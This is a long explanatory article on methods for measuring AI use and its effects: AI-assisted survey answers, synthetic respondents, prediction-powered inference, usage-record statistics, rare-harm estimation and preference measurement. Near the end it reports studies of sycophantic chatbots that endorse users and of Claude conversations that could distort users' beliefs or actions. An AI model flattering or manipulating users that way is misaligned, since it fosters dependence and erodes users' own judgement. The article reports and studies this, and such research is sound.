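Published estimates of how often people use AI to help with their answers range from 0% to 35%. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have done so for reasons other than using AI.

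The best evidence of how often people use AI to answer surveys comes from what they typed into ChatGPT while taking them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. An AI model judged that ChatGPT had contributed to at least one answer in 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase in more than three years. Although 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once, the heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

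The 1% could be too low, because about three quarters of the participants also used other chatbots at least monthly and the researchers did not have records of that use. Their total also included surveys that people had abandoned or didn't qualify for, which probably lowered the rate. But the study left out people who seldom use ChatGPT, so the rate for Prolific as a whole could be lower.

Sehgal and colleagues also asked 2,500 Prolific participants whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. When they asked directly, 11.3% said yes. They asked most participants through a *list experiment*, which hides individual answers. Each person reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true for them. A random half see a list that also includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. If the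 averages were 1.20 without the statement and 1.34 with it, the estimate would be 14%.

The list experiment's estimate was 14.2%, close to the figure from asking directly, but both are probably far too low. In a follow-up, about 63% of participants said they used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a survey, as in the donated chat histories, the overall share would be at least 43%. The 68% may be too high for other participants, because the people who donated their histories had made about 1,750 submissions each and so had more opportunities than most to use it. Even so, people probably forget small amounts of help or don't think they count, and a list experiment can't correct for that.

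Westwood and Frederick (2026) estimated a rate of AI help above 1% when they audited one platform for unusual typing speeds and pasting. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that a rate of 4.4% would inflate a result by 2.3 points. The AI-assisted answers would then have to differ from the others by about 52 points on average, which is plausible for a knowledge test but unlikely for most opinion questions. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire or full method, and see no sign that they first applied the usual measures against AI help.

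Asking people not to use AI may reduce the problem, but researchers seldom enforce the rule. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases in which someone used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban and the researchers then decided whether to pay. The researchers paid in all 60. Ordinary AI agents may follow such rules more often than people do. Xu and Malkin, in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), found that agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

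Deleting suspicious responses can introduce a new bias into research about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. The Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 after the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test. They are probably right to interpret this as evidence that AI answers distort results. But people who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do, so deleting their responses would remove some heavy AI users from a study of attitudes to AI. Researchers can show how much the deletions affect their findings by reporting results with and without the suspicious responses.

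### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers and companies use synthetic respondents openly. They describe a person to a model, usually by age, sex, education, income and politics, and ask it to answer as that person would. Argyle and colleagues (2023) called the results "silicon samples" and reported that they resembled the answers of many human subgroups. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* describes another study in which models reproduced people's answers roughly as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

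Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic answers varied much less than human ones and depended heavily on the prompt and the model version. Too little variation can make differences between groups look more important than they are. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 2 among people and 1 among synthetic respondents, the same half-point gap between men and women is a quarter of a standard deviation in the human data but half of one in the synthetic data.

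*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared predictions from several OpenAI models with a survey of 1,500 Americans. On approval of President Trump, the best model's percentages were off by 4 points on average and the worst model's by 23. For demographic groups, the best model was off by 8 points on average. It predicted that 85% of Black Americans disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the survey.

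Morris then asked about a proposal too recent to be in that model's training data, which would limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. In the survey, 28% were in favour, 43% were against and 29% didn't know. Of the model's answers, 59% were in favour, 41% were against and none were "don't know". Generating more answers would not have corrected this bias.

Morris carried out the study for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. Current models may do better, but he found that GPT-5 and o3 did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini, so newer models are not automatically better at this task. More detailed profiles may help. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds people's attitudes and moral views to their demographic details, and Park and colleagues (2024) got better results from interview transcripts than from demographic descriptions. These methods still require researchers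 to reach real people first. In September 2026, *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* concluded that synthetic respondents could help find badly written questions but could not replace people when researchers want to estimate how common something is or test whether a treatment works.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, takes a similar position. In its 2026 report, Rothschild and colleagues accept synthetic respondents for testing a questionnaire before people see it, for example to find a question that leads to the wrong page. They consider it riskier to fill gaps in human data with synthetic respondents, and riskiest to replace people with them. They recommend the term "synthetic responses" over "synthetic samples", because no people were sampled, and they want researchers to disclose how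 many human respondents a study had. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the groups that cost the most to survey, where a cheap substitute is most tempting.

Synthetic respondents are particularly ill-suited to research on the effects of AI, because people's experience of chatbots changes within months and a model can only extrapolate from what people said before its training ended. Morris's zoning question suggests that such extrapolation can be badly wrong.

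### Correcting many model answers with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* offers a way to use model answers without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general method for combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. In a survey, the model predicts an answer for everyone, a random sample of people also answer for themselves, and researchers use the difference to correct the model's average:

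estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

The first sum covers N people for whom researchers have only a profile, X, and the model's prediction, f(X). The second covers n people who also gave a real answer, Y. If the model predicts "yes" too often, it should do so about equally in both groups, so the second term removes the error. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model is inaccurate.

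Suppose researchers have profiles of 10,000 workers and want to know how many think AI has improved their work. The model predicts that 60% would say yes. The researchers also survey a separate random sample of 500 workers and compare their answers with the model's predictions.

| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker says yes | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Worker says no | 80 | 170 | 250 |
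| Total | 305 | 195 | 500 |

Among these 500 workers, the model predicts 61% and the true figure is 50%, so the prediction is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from the model's 60% prediction for all workers gives a corrected estimate of 49%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model is right about individuals. The variance of the estimate is approximately:

variance = var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n

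In the example, the model correctly predicts the answers of 79% of the workers, close to the roughly 80% that Morris found for whether a person approved or disapproved of Trump. Adding the model's 10,000 predictions to the 500 human answers reduces the margin of error from ±4.4 points to ±4.0, about as much as adding 95 more human respondents would. If the model were right for 95% of the workers, the result would be as precise as a survey of about 2,000 people.

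If the model were wrong about more than about a quarter of the workers, the basic method would be less precise than ignoring the model. A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this risk by giving poor predictions less weight. Neither version corrects for self-selection. If the 500 workers volunteered because they like AI, the correction will move the estimate towards the views of people who like AI.

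### When AI asks the questions

Human interviewers can follow up on vague answers, but they are expensive, so large surveys mostly use fixed questions. AI interviewers can ask everyone follow-up questions, as Claude did in Anthropic's interviews with more than 80,000 users. In the AAPOR report, Rothschild and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,200 participants in which follow-up questions from AI made people's answers considerably more specific and detailed. In a separate study of 399 people, AI interviewers did worse than human ones on sensitive questions and complicated situations. But some people may find it easier to admit something embarrassing to a machine, so which interviewer is better probably depends on the topic.

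Flexible interviews are harder to compare because the AI doesn't ask everyone the same questions. Suppose young and old people are equally worried about losing their jobs. In both groups, 20% mention this worry without a follow-up question and another 10% would mention it only if asked one. Suppose also that the AI asks a follow-up of 80% of young people but only 40% of old people, perhaps because young people write longer answers. Then 28% of young people and 24% of old people will mention the worry, and the four-point difference will come entirely from how often the AI asked follow-ups.

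The AAPOR report rates the risk as low when AI only switches between text and voice, moderate when it translates or rephrases questions, and high when it writes new ones. Rothschild and colleagues recommend limits on what the AI may ask and a full record of each interview. In the job example, researchers could use that record to compare people who received the same number of follow-ups, or they could analyse only what people said before the first follow-up. A simpler solution is to give everyone the same number of follow-ups and let the AI choose only the wording.

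Answers can also be biased when a company's AI product interviews people about itself or about AI in general. People may be more polite about AI when an AI is asking, and an encouraging reply to praise could prompt more of it. Those who dislike talking to a chatbot may also decline the interview. To measure how the interviewer affects answers, a company could recruit people before telling them who will interview them, randomly assign them to its own model, a competitor's model, a human interviewer or a written form, and compare how positive their answers are.

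Claude also sorted Anthropic's interviews into categories, but Rothschild and colleagues advise against relying on language models alone to evaluate language models' work. Human coders could sort a random sample of the transcripts without seeing Claude's categories, and researchers could then use prediction-powered inference to correct the totals for all the interviews.

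## Measuring from the records of AI companies

Surveys depend on what people remember, notice and are willing to admit. AI companies can instead study *usage records*, the conversations and activity data they hold about their users. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both use roughly the same method to turn private conversations into published percentages.

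### From a conversation to a percentage

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied conversations from OpenAI's consumer product. They found that non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the size of the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI has since continued this work in a public dataset called Signals, which began with 100,000 messages from each month. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the steps:

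1. OpenAI draws messages at random. It leaves out people who say they are under 18, people who have opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that it has closed or banned.
2. A language model removes names and other identifying details, and OpenAI separates the text from the user's account.
3. Another model, GPT-5 mini, reads each message with up to ten earlier ones for context and chooses labels from fixed lists, such as "work" or "not work".
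4. OpenAI counts the labels, adds a little random noise to make it hard to learn anything about a single message, and publishes the shares.

No researcher reads the messages. The noise OpenAI adds matters little for worldwide figures, but smaller groups have a larger sampling error. If a US state contributes 200 messages and 20% are about writing, the margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points before the noise is added.

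Anthropic's equivalent is the Economic Index. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1 million conversations from the Claude website and app, and 1 million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matched the conversations to a government list of job tasks and classified them as "automation", where the user handed over a task, or "augmentation", where the user worked on it with Claude.

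The report compares countries with a usage index:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

Israel scored 7 and India 0.27. The index measures only a country's relative position. Suppose a country has 2% of the world's working-age population and 4% of Claude use, giving it an index of 2. If its use grows by half while world use doubles, its share of use falls to 3% and its index to 1.5, even though its people use Claude more than before.

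### People, conversations and messages

A percentage from usage records can describe people, conversations or messages, and the choice can reverse a result. For example, if one user has nine chats about cooking, with two messages in each, and another has one chat about code, with 42 messages, then cooking accounts for 90% of the conversations but 30% of the messages.

| What the researcher counts | Cooking | Code | Share that is about code |
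|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Conversations | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Messages | 18 | 42 | 70% |

The Economic Index mostly counts conversations. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. Signals gives every message the same chance of selection, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI acknowledges that this changes some of the shares. Someone comparing a figure from the 2025 paper with a later one from Signals could mistake the new sampling method for a change in how people use ChatGPT.

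Press reports sometimes confuse messages with users. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all ChatGPT messages in the study. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reported that 46% of users were under 25. If young adults each sent twice as many messages as older ones, they would send 46% of messages while making up only 30% of users.

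The same caution applies to trends. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over in France and Czechia rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. More people in this age group may have joined, or those who already used the service may have started to write more. Younger people may also have moved to another chatbot.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts weekly active users instead of messages, which is a better measure of how widely people have adopted ChatGPT. But a person with two accounts may count twice, and a couple who share one account will probably count once.

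### What the labels measure

The results depend partly on which model labels the conversations, and companies replace these models often. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for their August 2025 data, whereas the previous edition had used Sonnet 3.7. When they relabelled the August data with the older model, the share of automated conversations fell from 49% to 45%, so four percentage points of the increase since the previous edition came from the change of model. Users were still handing over more whole tasks than before, but a smaller increase might have disappeared after relabelling.

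Labels also depend on what a model can infer from a transcript. The instructions for OpenAI's work label, which OpenAI publishes in full, give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not about work. A beautician might ask it for work. OpenAI tested its labels against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that a chatbot's users agreed to share for research. Outside researchers ran the chatbot on OpenAI's models. The test measures how well the labels work on WildChat, whose users may write about different things from ordinary ChatGPT users.

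A task label doesn't record the user's occupation either. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Managers presumably use Claude to write documents or analyse figures, which is labelled as the work of other occupations.

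Earlier editions of the Economic Index also relied on seven-day samples, which can fall in an unusual week. Anthropic now samples continuously and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample includes weekdays and weekends in their usual proportion, but only a longer series can show that a rise in tax questions is seasonal.

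### What the records leave out

Usage records exclude everyone who doesn't use the product. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, point out that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT in June 2025, and 20% had never heard of it. Chatbot use has spread since then, but the people who still don't use chatbots are unlikely to be a random sample of the population.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots (non-adopters), and surveyed 136 non-adopters and 94 regular users about which tasks mattered most to them. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks in their top three, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. Regular users put more weight on writing, creative work and finding their way around technology. A company that studied only its own logs might wrongly conclude that hardly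 anyone wants help with organising care, because the people who want it haven't started using the product.

Many of the interviewees weren't opposed to chatbots. One had been waiting for her younger sister to show her how to use ChatGPT. But Zhou and colleagues recruited their survey participants through Prolific, so even their non-adopters were probably comfortable online. They report that only 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chatbot, which makes non-users hard to find through the usual research panels.

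Each company's records also omit its competitors' users, so they can't represent AI use in general. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small part of ChatGPT use, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude use in the Economic Index. Different labels may explain some of the gap, but programmers may also prefer Claude. The user bases also differ by gender. OpenAI reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use, whereas women made up only 12% of the Claude users in Anthropic's linked survey.

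Studies of a company's records may leave out even some of its own products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes business and education accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says the work understates use at work and in education. Leaving out business products can also misrepresent how people use AI. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API records as automation, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude's website and app.

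For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to judge from anonymised transcripts how successful it had been. A transcript may show that Claude wrote a job application, but it usually can't show whether the person then sent it or got the job. Linking a survey to the records fills part of this gap, but only with what people believe about their work. In the June survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, but Anthropic rightly warns that their skills might still be eroding.

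Frequent use of AI for a task doesn't show that the task is important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions, but scientists in a survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to research results.

Basic facts about users are also uncertain. OpenAI relies on the ages users report, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 18 counts as an adult. It estimates location from IP addresses, which can put a VPN user in the wrong country. It guesses gender from first names, using only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time. This works badly where men and women share many names, and OpenAI omits countries where it can classify fewer than half of active users.

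### Counting rare harms

A survey of 1,000 people can't measure a problem that affects fewer than one in 1,000, so company records may be the only practical source of data on the rarest harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated three of them. The last column of the table applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

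| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added, because some people show more than one kind of sign. In the row on suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure includes implicit ones. The 0.07% of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania is a weekly share. The monthly share would be the same if the same people showed signs every week, but about 0.28% if they were different people each week.

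OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these signs, had clinicians review them, and used an automated system to find conversations that fit. It calls the results initial estimates that may change substantially. The main difficulty, which OpenAI explains in a footnote, is that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

Two quantities describe the accuracy of such a test. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among 1 million users, the results would be:

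| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No real signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The system flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share, and only about 39% of the people it flags (630 of 1,629) are real cases. The problem is much smaller for common categories. If 30% of messages are about work, a much less accurate labeller, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, would label 30.5% of messages as work, because the work messages it misses nearly offset the other messages it wrongly labels as work.

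Researchers who know how accurate the test is can correct the result with the *Rogan–Gladen* formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0007, or 0.07%. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity the researchers assume. Each row below starts from the same 0.163% of users flagged.

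| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.070% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 0.090% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.126% |
| 90% | 99.8% | Below zero, which is impossible |

Changing sensitivity by 20 percentage points moves the estimate less than changing specificity by 0.05 points. Specificity is also hard to measure that precisely. If clinicians reviewed the conversations of 10,000 users without real signs and found that the system had wrongly flagged ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from a negative number, which is impossible, to almost 0.13%.

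It would be more efficient for clinicians to review a random sample of flagged users, if those users' privacy allowed it. In the example, 1,000 reviews would show that 39% were real cases, give or take 3 points, so at least about 0.06% of all users were affected. This would still miss cases the system did not flag. Only about one in 14,000 unflagged users is a missed case, so to find them, clinicians would do better to review conversations that the system came close to flagging.

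OpenAI doesn't publish its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected its estimates for the system's errors. If 0.07% is the share of users that the system flagged, its specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because false alarms can't outnumber the users flagged. With a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be about 0.02%, or 180,000 people instead of 560,000. If the system raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people.

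OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. Their agreement doesn't show how reliably anyone can recognise psychosis from what a user types.

Heavy users could also be flagged by mistake more often. Suppose the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a single flagged message is enough to count the user. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly counted that week, and someone who sends 300 has a 0.3% chance. Heavy users would then appear more troubled than light users even if nobody had any symptoms. OpenAI doesn't explain how it uses flagged messages to decide which users to count, so outsiders can't tell whether this affects its figures.

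### Prevalence and cause

Even a perfect count of troubled users would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. Suppose that 0.05% of all adults show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, and that these people are 1.4 times as likely as others to use a chatbot. About 0.07% of chatbot users would then show such signs, even if chatbots had caused none of these cases. The weekly figures could also understate the harm, because anyone a chatbot made so ill that they stopped using it would no longer be counted.

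Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare studying health effects with platform data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Such data have no comparison group. As an alternative, they outline a study of chatbot use and depression among 13- to 17-year-olds. Researchers would recruit teenagers who had never been diagnosed with depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months through app logs and their own reports, and count new episodes of depression. They would then adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

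This design establishes whether the chatbot use or the diagnosis came first. It doesn't fully remove selection bias, because teenagers who are already becoming depressed may turn to a chatbot for support before anyone diagnoses them. Randomised trials can remove this bias, but they would need to be very large to detect an effect on something as rare as psychosis. OpenAI's published usage data would help little with Parikh and colleagues' example, because the data exclude people who say they are under 18.

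OpenAI also says that an update to its model cut undesirable responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. This reduction is measured against OpenAI's own rules for good replies. The update may well have helped people, but showing that would require data on how they were doing afterwards.

### Who can check the figures?

Anyone may download and reuse the Signals data, and outsiders can try OpenAI's published labelling instructions on other conversations. But they can't draw and relabel a new sample of ChatGPT messages to see whether they get the same shares. OpenAI hasn't published even the labelling instructions for the figures on psychosis and suicide.

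Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregated results independently. This let outsiders choose the questions, which Anthropic admits companies' own publications often don't do. The groups still had to trust Anthropic's sampling and labelling. They could have tested part of the process if Anthropic had mixed in artificial conversations whose correct labels only the groups knew.

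Anyone can read the conversations in public collections such as WildChat, so other researchers can fully check findings based on them. But Anthropic notes that these collections lean towards casual use. People who know that strangers will read their messages may also avoid the subjects that matter most for research on harm.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories, as Sehgal and colleagues did in their study of AI help with surveys. Donation gives researchers the full text without needing the company's permission, and they can link it to other information about the same people. But people choose whether to donate, and someone with an embarrassing history can refuse or delete parts of it first. Donated collections are also too small to measure rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 408 donors, as in Sehgal and colleagues'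 study, would include an average of 0.3 such people. Researchers would need about 143,000 donors to expect 100 cases in a week.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's non-public data, so they don't have to depend on the company's goodwill. They must be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The detailed procedure for these requests took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

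The right covers only online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A chatbot with that many users is covered only if the Commission decides that it counts as a platform or search engine and designates it. If the Commission designated only a chatbot's search function, researchers might still have no right to data on the private conversations where people talk about suicide or delusions. Where the right applies, a good first request would be for the error rates of the company's detection system and the evidence behind them. This would expose far less private information than a request for transcripts, and nobody outside the company can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction without those error rates.

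## Finding out what people want from AI

Usage records show what people do with AI, but not whether they are getting what they want. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may treasure the conversations or wish they could stop. Researchers can ask people what they want, which gives *stated preferences*, or infer it from what people choose, which gives *revealed preferences*. AI companies also train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers, so errors in measuring preferences can affect how chatbots behave.

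### Six ways to ask

| Method | Typical question | What researchers infer | Where the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How important is accuracy, from 0 to 100? | How much each quality matters | People may rate nearly everything as important |
| Ranked list | Put accuracy, speed and warmth in order | Which qualities matter most | The order doesn't show how far apart they are |
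| Open interview | What would you like AI to do for you? | Wishes that researchers hadn't thought of | People may want things they don't mention |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two answers is better? | Which behaviour people prefer | Both answers may be poor, or the better-liked one may mislead |
| Valuation | Would you give up AI for a month for $50? | What AI is worth to its users | People may act differently when the money is real |
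| Deliberation | What should be done, now that you have heard the evidence and discussed it? | What an informed public would want | The result may depend on the briefing and on who talks most |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to rate the importance of qualities in a chatbot on a slider from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, so the ratings don't show which quality people would give up for another. Ranking the three would force people to put one last, but it wouldn't show whether they cared about the order.

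Open questions avoid giving people a ready-made list, but someone then has to sort the answers. Mun, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 295 Americans for *Particip-AI*, sorted about a quarter of the answers by hand and had GPT-4 sort the rest. Agreement between GPT-4 and the human coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.51 for the benefits of developing an AI application to 0.87 for one of the questions about who would be affected. The survey asked what would happen if the application were developed and also what would happen if nobody developed it. Answers to the second question better predicted people's final decisions.

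Deliberation shows what people think after they have learned about an issue and discussed it. After a weekend of briefings and discussion, fifty citizens know more than the general public, so their conclusions no longer describe current public opinion. Their conclusions are useful to a government that wants considered advice, but a company that wants to predict its customers' reactions should ask people who haven't deliberated.

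Whatever the method, researchers have to decide whether to measure support for developing an AI application, willingness to use it, or both. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether applications such as an AI lawyer or nutrition adviser should be developed, and whether they would use them. Someone might support AI lawyers for people who can't afford a human one but never use one, or might use one while wishing it didn't exist.

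### Pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry model

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each a number. The usual way to turn many such choices into scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, s, and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that someone prefers A, and if A's score is 1 higher, the chance is 73%. The model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made, because the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

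Researchers fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. AI developers often also train a *reward model*, which predicts the score of any answer, including new ones. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A gap in preference scores doesn't show how strong people's preferences are. If 60% of choices favour style A, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or two groups may disagree strongly. The score also depends on who the raters are. Suppose one group prefers style A 70% of the time and another prefers it only 20% of the time. If the first group makes up 80% of the raters but only 20% of the chatbot's users, style A would win 60% of the raters' choices but only 30% of the users'.

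| | Raters | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% |
| Preference for A | 60% | 30% |
| Bradley–Terry score gap, A minus B | +0.41 | −0.85 |

A company that trained its chatbot on these raters' preferences would teach it style A, although users prefer style B 70% of the time. Hiring more raters from the same pool wouldn't help. If the company knew which group each person belonged to, it could correct the error by weighting the raters to match the mix of users. It could also give each group the style that group usually prefers, which would match users' preferences 78% of the time.

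### Who the raters are, and what they can choose from

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare PRISM and their own dataset, Meta's Community Alignment, with HH, an earlier Anthropic dataset.

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

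HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but fewer than a tenth as many people, so a few raters' tastes can strongly influence it.

PRISM was an early attempt to include people from many countries. Its participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English and took part through Prolific. They talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers can derive rankings from such ratings, but not the reverse. However, two people may give different ratings to answers they like equally.

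Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places when they counted only participants in Africa, and another fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. They also tested what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population appeared slightly better than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but the result was worse for people who weren't white.

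Zhang, Milli and colleagues identified another problem: people can only choose from the answers they see. A grieving person might want an answer that appeals to their faith, but if all the answers are secular, the data will show only which one they disliked least.

Researchers had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the answers to reflect different values, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose answers in English matched the values of only 41% of people. That figure excludes cases where participants chose the standard Llama answer, so it may understate how content people are with typical answers.

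A set of four ordinary model answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so other researchers can see where people disagree. The dataset's 3,603 raters came from a data-labelling platform, not from the YouGov survey, and may be less typical of their countries than the survey's respondents.

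### Choices that people might not endorse

People's stated preferences about chatbots can differ from their choices. In PRISM, the qualities participants had called important were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues caution that the models or the task design may partly explain this.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not. People whose chatbot endorsed them rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

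Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by writing all of the user's romantic messages. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they studied. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. A few users, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

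Many economists would still start from people's choices, with good reason. People usually know their own circumstances better than researchers do, and they can tell a survey that they value honest criticism without having to accept any. Someone going through a divorce may reasonably want comfort rather than a list of their faults. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that the high ratings could reflect a real desire to defer to AI, which isn't always harmful, and that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can also disempower the user.

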